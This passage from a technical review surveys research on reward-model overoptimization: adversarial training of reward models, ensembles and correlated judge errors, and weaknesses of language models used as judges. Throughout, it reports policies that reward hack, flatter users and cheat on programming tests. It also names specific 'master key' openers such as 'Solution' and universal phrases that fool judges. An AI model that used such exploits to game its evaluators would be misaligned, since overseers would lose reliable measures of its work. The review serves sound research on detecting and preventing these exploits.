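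To test a reward model, the team took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones, and tried to edit the bad responses so that they outscored the good one. The search tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. "Plausible swaps" replace words with alternatives suggested by another language model. For inserted sentences, an attack succeeded if adding an irrelevant sentence raised a good response's score at all. The table gives success rates in percent, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed attacks as 512.

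| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93 (98) | 95 (94) | 99 (49) | 2.33 |
| Crude edits | 67 (256) | 88 (176) | 96 (71) | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74 (226) | 68 (258) | 97 (76) | 2.04 |
| PGD | 89 (148) | 93 (123) | 98 (66) | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85 (163) | 92 (142) | 98 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 93 (128) | 94 (118) | 99 (61) | 2.23 |
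| Combined | 63 (276) | 65 (272) | 97 (83) | 0.03 |

The combined method nearly tripled the effort needed for the two kinds of attack it had trained on. But nearly two-thirds of those attempts still succeeded, and so did 97% of the plausible swaps, which no training method had covered. Tamber and colleagues argue that a smaller search budget would have made all the models look more robust than they are.

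Training against one type of attack often failed to protect against another. Training against edits gave little protection against inserted sentences, and in rerankers (models that sort search results), stronger training on crude edits made insertions more effective. Protection transferred somewhat better in reward models, where training on inserted sentences also gave some protection against edits. These results support Gleave's worry that a judge may need separate corrections for many kinds of exploit, but they are far from showing that the number grows exponentially.

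The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using either an ordinary reward model or a robust one that had gone through the combined training. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. Policies trained on the robust reward model won about 46% of comparisons, lost 39% to 43% depending on the settings, and tied the rest. The differences were statistically significant but modest. On the judge's scale, these policies scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher than those trained on the ordinary reward model, which had improved on the starting model by 0.21 to 0.29.

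The policies trained on robust reward models also stayed closer to the starting model, but the evidence suggests that this is not why they did better. Doubling the KL penalty, which holds a policy closer to the starting model, made the policy trained on the ordinary reward model worse, lowering its win rate over the starting model from 55.5% to 52.5%. These figures also suggest that this policy may not have been far past its peak. If so, the experiment mainly shows that a robust reward model guides training better, and is weaker evidence that it prevents a collapse.

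Accuracy on fixed tests again did not predict these results. The combined reward model scored slightly lower on preference benchmarks than the ordinary one (62.9% against 63.3%). A version with stronger adversarial training fitted held-out comparisons worse than the ordinary model but produced better policies.

### Removing known shortcuts

Other teams have tried to stop reward models from relying on features that have little to do with the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) started from 700,000 comparisons in which the longer response won about 60% of the time, so a reward model could easily learn to rely on length.

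Their remedy, robust reward model training, reuses responses written for other prompts. A response to the given prompt is labeled better than a response to a different one, and two responses to other prompts are labeled a tie. Ties between irrelevant responses of different lengths train the reward model not to reward length alone. The same applies to bold type, emojis and any other habit, including ones nobody has noticed. Labeling the new pairs costs nothing because these rules determine the labels. The team kept the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong, which brought the dataset to 2.4 million examples.

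They compared the two reward models using best-of-n and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses. Here, the reward model chose the pairs. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Policy | Ordinary, corrected | Robust, corrected | Ordinary, raw | Robust, raw |
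|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Best-of-64 | 40.5 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 43.3 |

Selecting from 64 samples instead of 8 raised the length-corrected win rate by 15 points with the robust reward model and by fewer than 4 with the ordinary one. The robust reward model's advantage is 11 to 22 points with the length correction but only 2 to 5 without it, so most of the improvement comes from shorter answers with about the same raw win rate. ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the preference for length, did almost as well in DPO, with a corrected win rate of 48.3%, though its raw win rate was lower, at 37.1%.

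In a more controlled test, Liu and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. When they then added it at random to new responses, the ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than the robust one did. Robust training lowered accuracy on reasoning problems from 94.6% to 90.6% but raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Bukharin and colleagues later found the method a strong competitor to their own Adv-RM, though training against Adv-RM remained stable for longer.

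The paraphrase training in *reWordBench* targets sensitivity to wording. Its loss is

(J(y) − s)² + α(J(y) − J(ỹ))²,

where s is the human score for a response, ỹ is a machine-written paraphrase and α is the weight on consistency, usually 10. The benchmark applies 28 changes that should not affect which of two responses is better, from typos to swapping the format in which two mathematical answers appear. The format swap alone cut one leading model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

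The reward model trained only on paraphrases, but it also became more robust to the other changes. Its average loss of accuracy fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. However, it lost some accuracy on unaltered inputs, including nearly six points on safety questions. Adding the paraphrases to the training data without the consistency term helped less.

Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training did little against their attacks, and left it out of their combined method. This is compatible with the *reWordBench* result, because that benchmark applies the same changes whatever the reward model, while they searched for whatever fooled a particular one. Training a policy also involves that kind of search. Still, choosing the best of 64 responses with the paraphrase-trained reward model gave better answers than using an ordinary one, so consistency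 helps at least under moderate selection.

In *HARVE*, Bo Liu and colleagues (2026) edit a finished reward model without retraining it. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one of similar length that contains a specific flaw. Lawyers helped write the legal and compliance questions, which make up most of the set. On average, each of eight open reward models preferred the good response 68% to 84% of the time, but some did far worse on particular flaws. When the flawed response left out necessary caveats, one model preferred the good response only 21% of the time.

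The editing method changes only w, the weights that the reward model's final sum gives to its features. The team takes the pairs a reward model gets wrong and averages the difference in features between the flawed and the good response. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw. They then change the weights to

w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies along those directions and α sets the strength of the edit. On the targeted flaws, the models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often than before, a gain 13.7 points larger than that of the better of two fine-tuning baselines. On a separate benchmark, accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models. Since high accuracy on fixed pairs has so often failed to predict behaviour under optimization, HARVE's value for preventing overoptimization is still unknown.

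### An auditor beside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate detector. The detector, a small network called the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal features to estimate the probability, A, that a response got its score without exploiting the reward model. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor's examples of honest responses are responses people preferred, and its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that outscore the preferred response and differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction.

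Once this contest is over, the team trains an ordinary policy on the reward

R(x, y) · A^γ,

where γ sets the severity. On a test set of high-scoring responses, the Auditor gave honest ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, a response with a score of 0.9 would keep about 0.71 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Retrained" means a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses, without an Auditor. The sycophancy rate is how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and the gaming rate is how often it cheated on programming tests.

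| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward | Adv-RM | Retrained | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming rate (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Programs passing hidden tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

Adv-RM removed about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in gaming, while the Auditor removed 93% and 73%, respectively. Beigi and colleagues attribute the increases that remained under Adv-RM to its reliance on disagreement between reward models' scores, which does not expose flattery when the models share the same biases.

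Beigi and colleagues' explanation for the Auditor's lead over the retrained reward model is less convincing. They describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and the Auditor as continuous protection. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the reward multiplied by A^γ is a fixed judge too, and a strong enough optimizer could look for its errors. The Auditor may instead have done better because its examples of honest responses were checked against measures of the real task, which provided information that the human comparisons lack. Beigi and colleagues also say that their method may not catch failures caused by flaws in the preference data.

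### Updating the judge as the policy learns

Some methods, such as *Cooper* (2025), update the reward model throughout reinforcement learning. *Cooper* relies on a rule-based checker that is rarely wrong when it marks an answer correct. It reports less reward hacking and better overall results than training against a fixed reward model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to corrupt single steps of correct mathematical solutions and a process reward model to detect the corruption. The generator scores 1 for a wrong step that fools the reward model, 0 for a wrong step that is caught, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program labels each step by comparing it with a reference solution. When the reward model guided other models through mathematics problems, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with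 the strongest alternative. The gains came on unfamiliar problems, with none on the benchmark closest to the training data. The guided models chose among at most five candidates per step, which is far less optimization than reinforcement learning applies.

Both methods depend on tasks with answers that a program can check. On other tasks, a judge that adapts without new human verdicts may adapt in the wrong direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the judge and the policy can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

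### Delay or prevention

The tests differ in how hard they push and in how they measure the result:

| Study | Optimization against the robust judge | Yardstick for the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, followed past the ordinary peak | A gold reward model, or language-model judges and another reward model |
| Tamber and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, final policies compared | A language-model judge |
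| *RRM* | Best-of-8, best-of-64 and DPO | Benchmarks scored by a language model |
| *reWordBench* | Best-of-64, and fine-tuning on the winners | A language-model judge |
| Beigi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, followed through training | Task measures such as hidden tests, and a language-model judge |
| *HARVE* | None | None |

Robust training improved results in all five studies that optimized against the judge. This is good evidence that judge error causes a substantial part of overoptimization for reward models of up to about 9 billion parameters. The evidence that robust training prevents overoptimization is much weaker. In Adv-RM's experiments on real comparisons, it only delayed overoptimization. Adv-RM's gold-model runs and Beigi and colleagues' runs with the Auditor showed little decline, but a flat curve at the end of a run doesn't rule out a later decline.

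Even the length of the delay is uncertain, because Bukharin and colleagues measured it in training steps rather than distance from the starting policy. Tamber and colleagues' policies moved less when they trained on a robust reward model. If the same happened with Adv-RM, the policy may have taken two to three times as many steps but moved much less than two to three times as far. That would also fit the small change in peak quality.

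Mahmoud and colleagues found better evidence of prevention using a strong verifier that was a more capable model but had no adversarial training. In the science domain, the reference panel rejected between 19% and 28% of the criteria that the verifier newly credited. That share did not rise during training, so the policy did not become better at causing errors, although the verifier kept making them.

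The evaluation methods also have weaknesses. None of the teams had people compare the trained policies, and a language-model judge can miss what a person would notice. Human annotators confirmed 83% of Adv-RM's attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Gold-reward experiments exclude target error by design.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses artificial tasks for which a program can compute the true reward of every output exactly, so it needs no stand-in for the true objective. It compares policies trained on flawed verifiers with policies trained on the exact reward. Training on one overly generous verifier reduced the policy's true reward in every repetition, and a generous verifier of a different design reduced it further. The policy learned to pad its answers and kept doing so on problems unlike the artificial ones, where a standard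 overall accuracy score did not reveal the padding.

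## Whether ensembles of reward models act as a robust judge

Adversarial training can correct a judge's mistakes only after finding them. An ensemble, which combines several judges' scores into one, might block many mistakes that nobody has found, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges overrates 1% of outputs, independently of the others. Then three or more judges overrate the same output only about once in 100,000 outputs. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from a weakness that all five share, all five overrate one output in 200, and best-of-n sampling will probably find one within a few hundred samples.

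### Ways of combining scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the scores. Developers can also use the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes outputs the models score differently. The table applies these rules to invented scores from five reward models.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
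| Sound | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.4 | 6 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Fools one judge | 30, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 7.0 | 1 | 1 | −4.5 |
| Fools every judge | 8, 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8.4 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one because a single huge score outweighs four low ones. The other three rules rank it below the sound answer, but all four rules rank the third answer first. The minimum is the strictest rule, but under it one judge's mistaken low score can sink a good answer.

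Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that two equally accurate reward models may score every response to a prompt several points apart, because each model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. This shift doesn't change which response has the highest mean score across the ensemble, but it can make the median and the minimum meaningless. They solved this by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

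### Two early experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five proxy reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

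With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization, but taking their mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced its gains. The ensembles' results also held when training was extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

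Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained reward models on human comparisons for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, the reward models scored only whether a news article supported its summary. The team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. They could then compare "pretraining ensembles", whose five members were pretrained separately, with "fine-tuning ensembles", whose members all came from the same pretrained model.

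On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate, but their scores diverged on outputs that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining gave the same summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. A judge with the same pretraining therefore revealed only about half as much overrating as one with different pretraining.

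The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected output above one from the starting policy. The results use best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue, and the ensembles average their members' scores.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model (%) | Fine-tuning ensemble (%) | Pretraining ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
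| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models gained 2.5 to 5.8 points over a single model, roughly twice as much as ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But on summaries, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models did only about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, so a larger judge may be a simpler way to get some of the benefit. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

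Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. On the dialogue task, with the smallest reward models and a single model as the judge, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the average score the larger model gave the policy from 1.43 to −0.35. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble.

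The team then looked for habits that every member of a pretraining ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, the share rose to about 50%, and training against any one of three of its five members had the same effect. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict the article.

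### Why the conclusions differ

Coste and colleagues' better results are more likely due to their labels than to greater diversity, which their ensembles lacked. The ensemble members differed only in fine-tuning, the weaker kind of diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Randomly flipped labels favor no particular feature, so what a reward model wrongly learns from them probably depends a good deal on its seed, and combining several models removes much of it. People's mistakes are more systematic. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that tired or confused labelers may fall back on simple signs of quality such as length, bullet points or politeness. Every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same signs.

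The two teams also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues' gold-reward experiment excluded target error by design, and one of their sample answers shows what a gold score can miss. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself much less, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. One answer from a small model proves little, but training an ensemble to agree with a gold model does not teach it to correct mistakes that the gold model overlooks.

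Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, and with a general-purpose language model, which was not trained on them. They measured more overoptimization in reinforcement learning with the language model, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the ensembles' errors. They also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores during a run, when a policy may not yet have gained as much reward as it could at that distance from the starting model. This difference probably matters less than the labels, because Coste and colleagues' longer runs were so stable.

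### Averaging weights instead of scores

A conventional ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every output. Ramé and colleagues avoid this cost by averaging the models' weights:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M)/M,

where φᵢ is the full list of weights in reward model i. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. It works here because all the models start from the same pretrained network and remain close enough for the points between them to be good models too. WARM therefore cannot use the separately pretrained members that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

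Ramé and colleagues use a simplified network to compare averaging reward models' scores with averaging their weights. If each training run learns a feature with probability p, then over many runs the feature's influence is proportional to p when scores are averaged and to p² when weights are averaged. It is p² because both the part of the network that detects the feature and the part that uses it must have learned it. A quirk learned in one run out of five therefore has 20% of the influence of a feature learned in every run under score averaging, and 4% under weight averaging. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, weight averaging did memorize fewer of the false ones than score averaging, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

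By the same formula, a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight under both methods. If every run learns to reward length, for example, WARM rewards length as much as any single run does.

In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The same language model supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons, so this experiment also excludes target error. Quality still collapsed eventually, and averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise peak quality.

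*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared WARM and ensembles with a method that trains several specialized parts of a network and then merges them into one reward model. On a 1.1-billion-parameter base model trained on human preferences, this method generally kept a higher gold score than WARM or ensembles using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, but its gold score also declined after peaking.

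### How much correlated judges add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze what averaging can achieve. Suppose that J judges score on a common scale, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With independent errors, this would be σ²/J. Dividing σ² by the actual variance gives the effective number of judges:

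J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For five judges with ρ = 0.6, J_eff = 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because J_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

Now let an optimizer draw K outputs and keep the one with the highest mean score. If the errors have light tails, then apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the ensemble overrates the winner on average by at most

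√(2σ² · log K / J_eff).

The winner's true quality is at most twice this amount below that of the best available output. The table gives the limit on overrating for σ = 1.

| Judges | J_eff | Best-of-100 | Best-of-10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Five, ρ = 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited number, ρ = 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Five, independent | 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The formula also shows how much more search an ensemble allows. An ensemble with K^J_eff outputs has the same limit as one judge with K outputs. One judge reaches a limit of 3.0 at 100 outputs, the five correlated judges reach it at about 870, and five independent judges would reach it at ten billion.

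These are upper limits, not predictions. Reinforcement learning can also move the policy to outputs where the judges' errors are larger or more correlated. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the assumption about errors holds throughout the search. They say the result does not cover a policy whose training breaks that assumption.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

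Each judge's error can be split into a part c that all the judges share, the common-mode error, and a part u that belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent, then

- variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Averaging the scores of several reward models does not reduce an error they all share, and that error does not affect how much they disagree. Strong disagreement may therefore be harmless, because averaging reduces the errors that cause it, and models that agree closely may still share a serious error. Models can also disagree and share an error at the same time. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization runs, reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's outputs as training went on, yet they all rewarded longer summaries.

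Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal common-mode error. Suppose that five judges all give an answer two more points when it contains a list. Perhaps lists make answers two points better, or perhaps they add nothing and every judge overrates them. The scores would be identical. More generally, let q be an output's true quality, eⱼ judge j's error, and h any quantity that varies from output to output and averages zero. Then

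q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h).

The right-hand side describes a world with different true qualities and different shared errors but identical scores. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, or further assumptions, can distinguish this world from the one on the left-hand side. For the same reason, Adv-RM misses errors that its two reward models share.

Outside evidence, such as a stronger model's scores, can also mislead. The stronger model's random errors look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble, which makes the ensemble seem worse than it is. Using two references with independent errors solves this problem. But if a reference has the same bias as the ensemble, the bias won't show up in the measurement.

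### An audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured real ensembles, using a reward model from a separate family as the reference. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With best-of-32, moving from a single reward model to all four reduced the overrating of selected answers by 33% for one small language model and 46% for another. The quality gap between the selected answer and the best available one fell by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore reduce overrating substantially without selecting much better answers. These figures compare the ensemble with one particular reward model, so part of the change may reflect the choice of that model.

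A second audit avoided this problem by testing every combination of five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. The full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble was right on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. No more elaborate way of combining the scores, including taking the minimum or using weights based on the correlations, was reliably better than the mean.

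The evidence is limited to small language models, and the second audit used only one model, which rarely solved the problems. Afrin and Shihab also derived a way to use real data to certify an upper limit on the ensemble's error, but they had only 80 pairs of answers and estimate that an informative limit would take about 100,000.

### How similar current models' errors are

One might expect judges built by different companies to make more varied errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven companies. In three tasks, the models judged how two sentences were related or which of two explanations was more plausible, with the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The fourth task was RewardBench. Kohli also calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the models had made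 mistakes independently, allowing for some items being harder than others.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) | Vote if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence relations) | 2.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI (sentence relations) | 2.4 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

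The vote beat the best single model on only one task, by 0.2 points, though a developer without the correct answers would not know which model was best. On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar, and the pair with the most similar errors, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. More complex ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the plain vote and what independent errors would allow, apart from one unstable method that closed more of it on RewardBench but did worse than the plain vote elsewhere.

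Some of these "errors" are disagreements with a narrow human majority on ambiguous sentences. But the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's simulated panels of human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the first three tasks, so people seem to make more varied errors than these models do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one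 especially tempting wrong answer, which would also attract people.

Two models' mistakes coincided more often when the models shared a developer or architecture, and also when both were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gave to every answer. A developer who replaces an ensemble's members with stronger models should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them in common. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

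None of these tests optimized an output against the judges. They measure how often the judges' errors coincide on ordinary questions, but an optimizer searches for the cases where those errors coincide.

### Which errors an ensemble removes

Using the earlier notation, where H is the evaluators' verdict and V is the intended value, the mean score of an ensemble is

V + (H − V) + c + the average of the judges' separate errors.

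Averaging shrinks only the last term. It works well on errors that come from a random seed, the order of the data or a particular pretraining run, and these errors are a large enough share of judge error that ensembles delay overoptimization in most of the experiments. Averaging does not reduce c, the judge error that all members share. The preference for lists is probably part of c, since the people who labeled the dialogue data chose answers with lists no more often than they rejected them. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement also leaves c unchanged, because shared error does not make the members' scores differ.

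Ensembling doesn't remove target error, H − V, because reward models that learn from the same kind of labels are all trained to predict the same H. If each one learned H perfectly, the mean, median and minimum of their scores would all equal H. For example, a hundred judges trained on the verdicts of people without medical knowledge can all approve a wrong drug dosage.

An ensemble could reduce target error if its members were trained on labels from evaluators who miss different errors. A judge trained on doctors' verdicts would give the answer with the wrong dosage a low score, and an ensemble that uses its members' lowest score would then reject it. Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Ramé et al. trained every member of an ensemble on the same labels for a given task, so their experiments do not measure how much this would help. Developers would also need to know which kinds of expertise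 their current evaluators lack, and they cannot learn that from an ensemble.

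## Language models as judges: known weaknesses and repairs

A reward model learns its standard from comparisons, and changing that standard means retraining it. A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge if a developer gives it a question, a response and instructions for scoring. Rewriting the instructions changes the standard. The model can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict, and it can apply a rubric of weighted criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers did. In rubric-based training, the reward is usually

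total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

A judge's ability to follow instructions is also a weakness. The judge reads the response in the same prompt as its own instructions, so it may follow instructions written into the response.

When a judge's job is to apply a rubric, its errors are easier to distinguish from flaws in the rubric itself. If a criterion asks for the correct dose of a drug and the judge gives credit to an answer that only names the drug, the judge has misapplied the rubric. If an answer meets every criterion but adds a dangerous falsehood that none of them covers, the rubric is at fault.

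### Constant answers and master keys

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that raise a judge's score when added to any text. Phrases found by attacking one model also worked on others, and could earn the maximum score regardless of the text. Judges that scored texts one at a time were much more vulnerable than judges that compared two texts.

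Judges that compare answers can also be fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a broader range of attacks and defences and also found that comparison protects judges only partly. In its tests, judges were more vulnerable overall on summarization and open-ended writing than on reasoning and factual tasks.

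Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler attack in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which they found by accident while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and only had to decide whether the response was correct. During training, the responses shrank to openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. Tiwari and colleagues' policy later learned much the same trick against a process reward model.

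The team then tested ten of these "master keys", including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, in percent. The worst case is the highest rate for any one master key on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
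| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| The same 7B model, trained to check answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same 7B model, with the repair (Master-RM-7B) | 0.1 | 2.9 |

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 examples from the 160,000 used for ordinary training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it wrong. No human had to check these labels, because a first sentence usually just announces a plan. The researchers trained the judge on the original and new examples together. The repaired judge agreed with human verdicts about as well as the ordinary one, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

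Ordinary training in checking answers produced most of the improvement, and the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining errors. The repair also worked on phrases the judge had not seen in training, as the team checked that the training data contained none of the ten master keys.

Adversarial training clearly succeeded here, but the case was favorable. The judge was given the correct answer, and "Solution" obviously does not answer the problem. The same method would not produce labels for a long, wrong answer that looks right.

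Rewriting a judge's instructions seems less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated improvement loop that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% largely by imitating wording the judge favored. The developers also refined a code-quality judge's prompt over six rounds, using 54 expert-labeled repositories, but this did not fix the judge.

### Choosing among a few answers

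A judge can also be too imprecise to be much use, even when nobody is attacking it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores released with the data, but picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

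Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of pairs.

Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better achieved 61% of the possible improvement, while scoring the answers separately achieved 21% on the same pairs. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, and the advantage was less consistent in a stricter test with four answers. The reference score still rose with so few candidates, so the problem was a weak signal rather than overoptimization. A test of resistance to attacks would not have revealed it.

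### When training exploits a misreading

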